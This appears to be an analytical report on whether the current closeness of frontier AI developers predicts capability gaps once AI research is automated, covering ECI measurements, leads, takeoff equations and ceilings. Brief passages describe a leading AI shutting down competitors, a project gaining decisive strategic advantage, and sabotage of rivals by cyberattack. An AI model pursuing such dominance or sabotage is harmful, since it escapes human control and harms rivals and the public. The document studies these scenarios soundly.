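# Whether present closeness among AI developers predicts gaps after AI research is automated

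## The question and the two expectations behind it

A frontier developer is a company whose best AI model is at or near the most capable available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual American examples, and DeepSeek is one of the Chinese companies that trail them. The leading developers are now months or weeks apart. They already use their models to help build the next ones, and some intend to go much further. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop with people from AI companies, government and universities.

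Forecasters disagree about how automating AI research would change the gaps between AI developers. Some expect that the first developer to automate its research would turn a small lead into a very large one. Others expect that quick copying and limited chip supplies would keep its rivals about as close as they are now.

### What AI research consists of

A developer makes a model by training it, which means running a program that adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model until its answers improve. A large training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Compute means the chips and running time used to train models, run experiments and operate AI systems that do research.

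Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explains in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) how both spending and research improve models. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Research lowers the cost of reaching each level, so a discovery that acts as a "2x compute multiplier" would let a company train the 40% model for $5 million. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, many of them small (about 1.2x), some around 2x and occasionally one around 10x. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year. If better methods accounted for all of that decline, a company whose methods were six months behind would need about twice the leader's compute to train an equally good model.

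Research scientists and research engineers produce these discoveries. The scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve compute. The engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. Toner and colleagues draw this distinction, but acknowledge that the two roles overlap and that a company also has to raise money, hire people and run its data centres.

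Automation of AI research means that AI systems write the code, run the experiments and choose the ideas. It is partial while people still do some of this work, and full when the work needs no human labour. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, proposing experiments, and setting the direction of a whole research programme. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading companies, so the automation of engineering is well under way.

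The step from partial to full automation is large. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half, research would go only twice as fast. People may also keep finding that progress requires some new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make, so they would remain central however much AI does.

Full automation creates a feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger, faster research workforce, which makes still better AI systems. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a developer can use an improved system almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI improving algorithms and data, with no increase in chips.

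Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which works against the loop. The returns to research effort, written r, measure the balance between the two. When r is above 1, the AI workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, and progress after full automation speeds up. Progress holds steady when r equals 1 and slows when r is below 1.

### Time lead and capability gap

Suppose two cars are driving along the same road, one a minute behind the other. They are half a kilometre apart in town, at 30 kilometres an hour, and two kilometres apart on the motorway, at 120, although the second car is still only a minute behind.

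The time lead between two AI developers is the calendar time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's system is than the follower's at the same moment. People often call both a "lead", and much of the disagreement about automation comes from switching between the two meanings. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), argues from historical cases that one project could come to dominate even without a sudden jump.

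Amodei measures the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and US models in both time and capability. He describes the model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, as close to the performance of US models seven to ten months older. On capability, he puts it behind the American models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, roughly as if DeepSeek had trained it with half the compute, and he calls this estimate generous to DeepSeek.

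Capability has no natural unit, so any figure for the gap depends on how capability is measured. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Outsiders can only score models they can use, so the leader may be further ahead than published comparisons show if it has a withheld model, meaning one that it runs only internally or offers only to selected users.

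### One project or many

The expectation of a runaway leader predates today's AI companies. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking to an investor who reinvests the interest on a bond. Reinvesting produces exponential growth (dy/dt = my), whereas investing the same sum regardless produces linear growth (y = mt). Yudkowsky thought that once an AI was improving its own ability to improve itself, the process would either peter out or run away within weeks or hours. He thought gradual improvement would require diminishing returns tuned with implausible precision. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an extreme case in which a seven-day lead over the nearest competitor grows large enough for the leading AI to shut its competitors down.

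The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard terms for this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technology and other advantages would be enough for complete world domination. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom observes that leading projects in past technologies were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A faster takeoff turns the same head start into a larger gap. A second project might begin its takeoff before the first had finished and still be far less capable when the first reached superintelligence.

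The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky from 2008 onwards. He expected AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, with no single project able to do it alone. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than everyone else put together. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which Christiano found conceivable but unlikely. But a company could fall far short of outproducing the world and still leave the second-best AI company a long way behind.

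In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked why the most advanced country isn't vastly ahead of the runner-up if knowledge leads to more knowledge. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8% a year against Australia's 3%, because it could easily import what others had already worked out. By contrast, the genetic improvements of early humans never reached chimpanzees, which fell further and further behind. Whether one AI project pulls far ahead therefore depends on whether improvements spread, and on how fast they compound before they do. Yudkowsky leaned towards a single winner mostly because he expected very high returns on reinvestment, and to a lesser degree because the AI designs of the day were so different that one project could hardly use another's improvements.

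That second reason has held up poorly. A retrospective on the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, concludes that Hanson was right on this point. AI designs converged on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer, so an improvement found in one project now transfers easily to others. The retrospective also agrees with Hanson about the importance of computing power, which makes a runaway project in somebody's basement implausible. Yudkowsky's arguments from secrecy and speed survive. A handful of well-funded companies could still keep their discoveries to themselves, and a loop could advance faster than leaked discoveries spread.

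### The claim about compounding, and the reply

The best-known recent version of the runaway argument, in Amodei's essay, is much milder. He wrote the essay in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, to defend US controls on selling advanced chips to China. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China got the chips too, both countries would have such systems; otherwise only the United States and its allies would, at least for a time. Because AI can eventually help make better AI, Amodei wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

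Amodei offered this as "at least the possibility" and said it was unclear whether the one-sided situation would last. The lead he describes would belong to a group of countries and depend on chips. In the same passage he assumes that several US companies will have the millions of chips they need, so he is not predicting that one American developer will leave the others behind. That prediction would need a further argument, because a chip embargo would not give OpenAI or Google a lead over the other.

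The reply begins with the fact that developers have been racing for years, with large rewards for getting far ahead, and their rivals have stayed close. Hanson observed in *Foom Update*, when the new systems were still mostly demonstrations, that the very best were not much better than the second and third best. He thought this counted only "weakly" against a future in which one system is vastly ahead.

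People who give more weight to present closeness point to its causes. One is spillover, in which knowledge found by one developer reaches others through papers, hiring, talk or imitation. Another is distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A third is that fast followers, developers that stay close by reproducing the leader's advances at lower cost, can skip the leader's dead ends. If these causes have kept developers close so far, they may continue to.

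Amodei's essay shows how easy it is to dismiss closeness among developers too soon. R1 essentially replicated o1, which OpenAI had previewed the previous September. Amodei thought this was possible because the new training method behind both models was still cheap enough for several companies to use, and he predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more. Nearly two years later, several companies still make strong reasoning models.

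### Why the record might not carry over

That whole record comes from a time when people did most of the research. People are scarce and slow to train, and they take what they know with them when they change employers. If research were automated, the size of a company's research workforce would depend on how much compute it has. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. The quality of that workforce would depend on how good the company's own model is, which until recently was true only to a small extent.

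Companies might also become more secretive. They sell their best models today partly because it is profitable. Toner and colleagues suggest that the more research automation matters to a company's competitive position, the longer it may keep its best model to itself. Rivals then couldn't distil that model by training their own on its outputs, and fewer human researchers would be carrying ideas between companies.

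None of this settles whether automation would widen or narrow the gaps. A follower would have automated researchers too, and they might be very good at working out how the leader did something. Automation is also gradual and already under way, so the most recent evidence on gaps comes from conditions somewhat closer to those in dispute than the evidence from 2023 does.

Both camps can interpret almost anything they see as consistent with their view. Toner and colleagues found this at their workshop, on the related question of whether automation will speed up AI progress. Participants who expected an explosion saw each bottleneck as a temporary problem with the tools, while those who expected a plateau saw each success as a sign that the easy tasks were being automated first. Similarly, a close race in 2026 fits equally well with the view that rivals will always catch up and the view that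 gaps will open only once the last human tasks are automated.

### Which gaps

The answer also depends a lot on which developers are compared. The top US companies buy similar chips and recruit from the same pool of people, so they differ mainly in ideas, money and how well they keep secrets. Export controls also separate US and Chinese developers. Press reports said DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had. He expected the difference to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres.

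The remaining comparison is between closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This gap determines how long only a few actors control a new capability, and Chan and colleagues mention that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so measurements of the open-closed gap and the US-China gap partly cover the same models. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic could grow while those two shrink.

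## How close the developers are, and what the measurements miss

Most published figures for the gaps between AI developers are based on the ECI. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, is useful for only a few years. The best models of 2026 get nearly everything right on the tests of 2023, so those tests no longer distinguish between them, and the models of 2023 would score close to zero on many of the newer tests. The ECI addresses this problem by linking the tests through models that have been scored on several of them.

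### How the index works

The method is item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, a, which measures how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model with C equal to D gets half marks and a model far above D gets nearly full marks. Epoch AI fits every C, D and a together, looking for the values that best reproduce the scores models actually got. As the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out, the models don't all have to take the same tests, and the index depends less on anyone choosing by hand how much each test should count.

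The index's scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to about a doubling of a model's time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.

Scores also change when new results come in, because Epoch refits all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored just under 150 in the data of 1 September 2026, but Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page listed it at 152 by early December. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the frontier, so a refit can create or erase a gap of a few weeks.

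### From points to months

A gap in points can be converted into time by dividing it by the frontier's rate of improvement. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 a year afterwards, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. At 15 points a year, a developer five points behind is four months behind, and the interval gives a range of 3.3 to 4.6 months.

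The same five-point gap would have equaled seven months at the 2023 pace, and would equal two months if the frontier moved at 30 points a year. A follower can therefore seem to catch up when the gap is measured in months, even if it hasn't gained any points on the leader.

It is hard to say which pace to use for late 2026. A later fit by Epoch AI gives 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Extending that trend gives a score of about 169 in early December 2026. The best model scored 173, up from 166 three months before, a pace of 28 points a year. But three months is a short time, part of the rise may come from refitting, and 173 is still inside Epoch's 90% prediction range. Depending on the pace used, a five-point gap equals anywhere from two months to a little over four months of progress.

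### Who has led, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months by Epoch AI's count. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

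That count tracks models, and companies have held the lead for much longer. In Epoch AI's September data, 13 reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic, so OpenAI was usually beating its own record. It led for three stretches of six to seven months each. Google took the lead between them, for 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days that autumn, and Anthropic ended the third in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. The seven-week figure is therefore a good measure of how fast new models arrive, but it doesn't show how often the lead passes to another company.

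The margins were small, though. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, although the 90% interval on Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159 to 166. Anthropic kept the lead until 3 September, when a new OpenAI model scored 166, two points above the model Anthropic had released two days earlier. The top ten models in the index on Epoch AI's *Models* page were then all from those two companies.

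Chinese developers have never held the lead. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 their best models trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For open-weight models, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025. It also puts the gap in capability at eight points. At a rate of 15 points a year, that gap represents more than six months of progress, not four, so a published lag depends on the method used to calculate it.

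### Counting months when models arrive in jumps

Companies release models every few weeks or months, and a follower's model almost never has exactly the same score as an earlier model from the leader, so the lag has to be estimated. scaling01 describes three ways to do this. Counting from the release of the frontier model just above the follower's score makes the lag too short, and counting from the one just below makes it too long. Fitting smooth lines to the scores and measuring the distance between them gives a steadier estimate but hides any recent break in the trend.

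For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. scaling01's preliminary estimate placed its score between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. That put Kimi K3 5.3 months behind if measured from GPT-5.3 Codex's release, or 4.4 months if measured from GPT-5.4 Pro's. Trend lines fitted to US and Chinese models gave a gap of 6.1 months.

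The table below shows the lags under each of the three definitions for the companies that trail OpenAI and Anthropic, based on the scores in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Each lag is measured in months and ends on the day the follower released its model. The trend column uses Epoch's trend line for the frontier.

| Company | Best model by 1 September | Score | Points behind Claude Fable 5 | Model above | Trend | Model below |
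|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (16 July) | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 August) | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max (2 August) | 156.4 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 (12 August) | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (13 August) | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (5 August) | 155.2 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

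Alibaba and xAI show how much the definition matters. Their models came out ten days apart and differ by less than 0.3 points. But GPT-5.3 Codex happens to fall between them, so counting from the model below puts xAI more than two months further behind than Alibaba. On the trend line the difference is about half a month. (Alibaba's trend figure falls outside its other two because the actual records of early 2026 ran a little below the line.)

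In late summer 2026, the clearest break in the ranking was between the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the six other companies, which were all four to eight months behind. Nationality explains little of the order among those six, since China's Moonshot was level with Google, and Alibaba, also Chinese, was slightly ahead of xAI and Meta. Google's place may already be out of date, because Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, lists a Gemini 4 model among the November releases.

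Developers look closer together on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 scored about even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on that index, whereas on the ECI it was five points, or about four months, behind. scaling01 found a similar discrepancy for Kimi K3, which was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. That index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability. This criticism is fair for ranking models overall, but it matters less for guessing who could automate AI research, because coding and running long tasks make up much of a research engineer's job.

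### Looking back and looking forward

The lags in the table measure how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level. The time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if both companies improve at the same steady pace, but a slower follower will take longer than the lag suggests.

scaling01 estimated the forward gap to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners. Extending the Chinese trend gave March 2027 as the date when a Chinese model would match it, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% band of 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's own steeper trend gave about eight and a half. These are forecasts, and they use scaling01's own preliminary score for Kimi K3, 155.5. Epoch AI's data of 1 September gave the model 157.3, which would bring the dates forward.

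For older models, the lag can be measured without a forecast, because Chinese models have already passed them. In Epoch AI's data, the first Chinese model to score above o1 came out seven months after it. The lag was nine months for o3, eight for GPT-5, six for Gemini 3 Pro and seven for GPT-5.2 Pro. No Chinese model had passed GPT-5.4 Pro by 1 September, six months after its release. The US frontier has therefore stayed roughly six to nine months ahead of China's for two years, without a clear trend.

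The capability gap has been much less steady, and whether it seems to be narrowing or widening depends on which two dates are compared. At the end of January 2024 the best Chinese model was nine points below the best American one. A year later, just after DeepSeek released R1, it was three points below. The gap grew to almost 11 points by the end of April 2026, then fell to five by 1 September, partly because of Kimi K3. Two days later OpenAI's new model widened it to nearly nine.

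### Models that outsiders can't test

All these figures come from models that Epoch could score. Anthropic employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the model's documentation, which scaling01 cites. The best public model at the time scored 156. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at about 161, with a wide interval of 158 to 166, and no public model reached 161 until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. If the February version was as good as the one Anthropic later described, the company had a model about five points better than any public model. That margin fell to about two and a half points on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI may also have had a similar model in private, so the public record could overstate or understate the gap between the two companies.

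Companies hold models back partly because they fear misuse, and governments can also keep models from users. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reported that Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos from all users in June 2026 after the US government intervened.

A public model can also be hard to score. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and an older Claude model answered them instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top where testers counted the substitute answers, but dropped significantly where they marked refusals as failures.

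### Release dates

A company's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model and then grows by up to a month each month until the next release. On 12 August 2026, Google's best public model was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, which put Google eight months behind by the model-above method. The next day it released Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the lag fell to just over five months. The drop reflects the timing of the release rather than a day of research progress. Flash is also Google's name for its smaller, cheaper models, so a larger one might have scored higher.

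Companies also differ in how long they take to release a finished model. scaling01 argues that US companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones and that this could add another month to the true gap.

### Tests near their ceiling, and tests that models have practised

Near full marks, a large difference in capability produces a small difference in score. By the formula above, going from 95% to 98% on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 72%. The best scores on many well-known tests are now in that range. By early December 2026, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was 97%, and Epoch AI's *Grok 3* page listed best scores of 98% on the hardest MATH problems and 96% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. Once scores on the harder tests also approach 100%, the index will barely distinguish the leaders, and one of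 them could pull ahead without much of its lead showing in the scores.

Developers can also train their models towards particular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the true gap between open and closed models is larger than the measured one. The choice of tests can also make a model look better than it is. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 covered vision or agent tasks, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned on launch day that early benchmarks might overstate the model's reliability on real work.

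An average score can be a reasonable summary of a model with uneven abilities, but it is a poor guide to any one ability. Kimi K3 was at the frontier in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that is useful in research, and it topped a ranking for building web pages. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

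### When a few months span a whole test

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to figures in two reviews by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. A developer eight months behind the leader would have had a model in November that scored under 1%.

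The scores depend heavily on the setup, meaning the software that connects the model to the test. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. But a commenter in kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that the scorecard itself included an estimate of about 30% for Sol with the setup Astra had used. Even with the same setup, the score rose by about 70 percentage points in two months.

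Something similar happened on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of less than 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5. Those two models came out five months apart and differ by nine points on the ECI.

The slope in the ECI formula, a, explains how this can happen. An expected score rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4/a points of capability. If a is 0.5, that is about nine points, or seven months of progress at 15 points a year. The same lag makes little difference to scores on a test with a gentler slope, or one that both models have nearly mastered. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 86% on GPQA Diamond, and the best model a year later scores 97%.

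Nobody knows which kind of test the remaining steps of AI research resemble. If choosing good experiments is like ARC-AGI-3, the leader could hand most of that work to its models while a company eight months behind could hand over almost none. If it is more like GPQA Diamond, both companies could automate it, though the follower's models would make more mistakes.

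## Why a constant time lead can become a growing capability gap

If a few months of progress can take a model from failing a test to nearly mastering it, faster progress would turn a lead of the same few months into a larger capability gap. Kokotajlo based an argument on this idea in 2019. He accepted Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", with many projects improving gradually side by side, but still put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

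### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

Kokotajlo's evidence was mostly military. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one nation could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as large an advantage as 30 years did then.

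Kokotajlo used a toy model to answer the common objection that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to pull ahead. In the model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. The leading project can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard, so it has more to work with than any single rival, even though its rivals together discover more. It therefore innovates slightly faster than the runner-up, and its lead in ideas grows.

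He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project does. In his scenario a one-year lead narrows to six months partway through the transition and may still be enough, because six months is by then worth 5 to 50 years at the old pace. (His post has 15 to 150 years, which doesn't match his own multiplier.)

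In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. He had confused the lead in ideas (those the leader has and the follower lacks) with the lead in calendar time. In his toy model, the lead in ideas grows, but his historical comparison needed the lead in calendar time to last while progress sped up.

If every project shares none of its discoveries, the leader's calendar lead lasts. Kokotajlo compared this case to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, which stay three seconds apart as the distance between them grows. But real projects share a lot. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind behind both cars supplied 90% of the acceleration. The distance still grows a little, but the time between the cars shrinks a lot.

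His assumptions are enough to calculate by how much. Suppose each project's own discoveries grow in proportion to the ideas it can use, and make up a constant tenth of the leader's progress. By the time progress is ten times faster, the lead in ideas has grown by about a quarter (10^0.1 is 1.26), while the time lead has shrunk by a factor of eight, from three years to four and a half months.

Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as stretching one to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. He still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably get far enough ahead. The toy model supports this only if the corporation's share of research then rises. If the share stayed at 30%, a three-year lead would shrink to about seven months once progress was ten times faster,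 but by his own rule it would need to be three years.

### The same result as an equation

The two cars illustrate a general result. It needs one assumption, that a developer's pace depends only on its own level of capability. If A is the level, then

dA/dt = f(A)

where f gives the pace at each level and is the same for both developers. The date doesn't appear in f, so a developer that reaches some level in March goes on exactly as it would have done after reaching that level in January. A follower that gets there L months after the leader therefore repeats the rest of the leader's path L months later:

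follower's level at time t = A(t − L)

The time lead is L and stays L. The capability gap is

A(t) − A(t − L)

which is the progress the leader has made in the last L months. That equals L multiplied by the leader's average pace over those months. So the gap grows if the leader is progressing faster now than it was L months ago, holds if the pace is the same, and shrinks if the leader has slowed down.

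After full automation, r determines which of these happens. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of this feedback loop, starts from the equation that economists commonly use, dA/dt = kA^r. In the versions he discusses, A often stands for efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a developer gets from a given amount of compute. When r equals 1, efficiency grows exponentially, and the follower stays the same number of doublings behind. When r is above 1, the number of doublings between the two developers rises, and when r is below 1 it falls. (Ord calculates r differently from Chan and colleagues, but in both versions 1 marks steady exponential growth.)

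Counting in doublings matters because subtraction can give a different answer. Suppose r is one half, so that efficiency grows roughly as the square of time. A leader at 4 might face a follower at 1, and later be at 100 when the follower is at 81. The difference in efficiency has grown from 3 to 19, but the ratio has fallen from 4 to 1.23. Ord finds the same ambiguity in chess, where AI has improved linearly when measured in Elo ratings and exponentially when measured in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The ECI is closer to a count of doublings, since five points corresponded to about a doubling of time horizon when the index launched. The time lead doesn't depend on the choice of scale, because the follower reaches the leader's old level on the same day either way.

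The strongest form of the runaway expectation doesn't separate the time lead from the capability gap. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that, once AI systems do most or all AI research, any gap will grow at an ever faster rate, so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. The equation gives an ever-widening capability gap only if r is above 1. Even then, the follower reaches each capability level L months after the leader.

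### What three months are worth

At the pace Epoch AI measured, 15 ECI points a year, a three-month lead equals 3.75 points. At ten times that pace, the same lead would equal 37.5 points, or two and a half years of progress at the measured pace.

Now suppose that the tenfold speed-up comes entirely from ideas that everyone gets at once. Both developers speed up on the same day, so the follower is still 3.75 points behind. But at 150 points a year, the follower covers those points in nine days.

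| Pace (points a year) | Time lead if each developer speeds up at its own level | Gap in points | Time lead if all speed up together | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 months | 3.75 | 3 months | 3.75 |
| 30 | 3 months | 7.5 | 46 days | 3.75 |
| 75 | 3 months | 18.75 | 18 days | 3.75 |
| 150 | 3 months | 37.5 | 9 days | 3.75 |

In one case, a developer speeds up when its own AI reaches a certain level, and in the other, it speeds up on a certain date. The leader's pace is the same in both cases.

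The figure of 37.5 points assumes that the leader has already kept up the tenfold pace for three months. While it is still accelerating, the gap is smaller. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the levels existing estimates suggest, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress would then take about five weeks. With r constant and above 1, the pace t months after automation is

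starting pace / (1 − t/T)

and T has to be 20 months for the pace to reach ten times its starting value after 18. If ECI points keep tracking doublings of efficiency, a follower three months behind goes from just under four points behind to eight after a year. It is 23 points behind after 18 months, and 38 points behind five weeks later.

So for the first year of such an explosion, the gap between developers might look ordinary. Edwards and Emberson found an eight-point gap between open and closed models in 2026. Most of the widening would come in the last few months, leaving little time to notice it.

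By this formula the pace becomes infinite after 20 months, which nobody expects to happen. Ord thinks one likely limit is the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to a better one that can take over the research. A loop that rewrites the software around a model can take seconds, while one that designs a better way to train a model from scratch can take months. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, and each generation improves on the last by the same proportion, progress settles into a fast but steady exponential. The gap then stops growing when it reaches L multiplied by the top pace.

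A fixed time lead can also feel much longer as generations get shorter, because it spans more of them. A follower three months behind is one generation behind if a generation takes three months, and about six generations behind if it takes two weeks.

### A faster leader, an earlier start and a ceiling

The two developers may not progress at the same rate from the same capability level. Suppose the leader is 10% faster at every level, perhaps because it has more compute. In ten months it makes the progress that would take the follower eleven, so the time lead grows by a tenth of the elapsed time. Over two years that adds 2.4 months to a three-month lead, but in an explosion that lasts six months it adds only 18 days.

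At 150 points a year, those 18 days add 7.5 points to the gap, which is twice the whole gap at the start. The original three-month lead now amounts to 37.5 points, bringing the total to 45. Most of the widening therefore comes from the faster pace, and only a small part from the leader's 10% advantage. A leader that wants a longer time lead would do better to build it before the explosion, when a small advantage has years to accumulate.

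Reaching full automation first can widen the leader's capability gap without lengthening its time lead. Suppose automation becomes possible at a certain level of capability and immediately raises the pace of progress from 15 to 150 points a year. The leader reaches that level three months before the follower. During those three months the leader moves at the new pace and the follower at the old one, so the gap grows from 3.75 points to 37.5. Extrapolating the follower's recent trend would put it two and a half years behind. But the follower then reaches the same level and speeds up too, and three months later it is where the leader was when the follower automated, so the time lead is still three months.

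Being first does lengthen the time lead if the follower needs something besides a capable enough model. For example, the follower might need an extra month to learn how to organise thousands of AI researchers. The leader could also use its three months to slow the follower down.

A ceiling on software progress would eventually close the gap. If both developers face the same ceiling, the leader reaches it first and stops, and the follower arrives L months later. In the example above, a ceiling 75 points beyond the level needed for automation would stop the leader after six months. The follower would then be 37.5 points behind and catch up over the next three months. If progress slowed gradually instead, the gap would start to narrow as soon as the leader was progressing more slowly than it had been three months earlier.

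*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to national economies. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate and one starts with eight times the other's output, that ratio stays the same. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the ratio keeps rising. But other countries can catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology.

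A leader would therefore have to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one. Forethought suggests that a country could do this by seizing the resources of the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A company could buy up most of the world's AI compute, lobby for favourable regulation, or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks.

The ceiling might also differ between developers. Ord lists several possible limits, including the training data available, the design of the chips and the best that neural networks can do. Progress could stall earlier because of a weakness in the AI system a developer started with. In that case, two developers could both stop improving while still far apart in capability.

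### When developers share some of their progress

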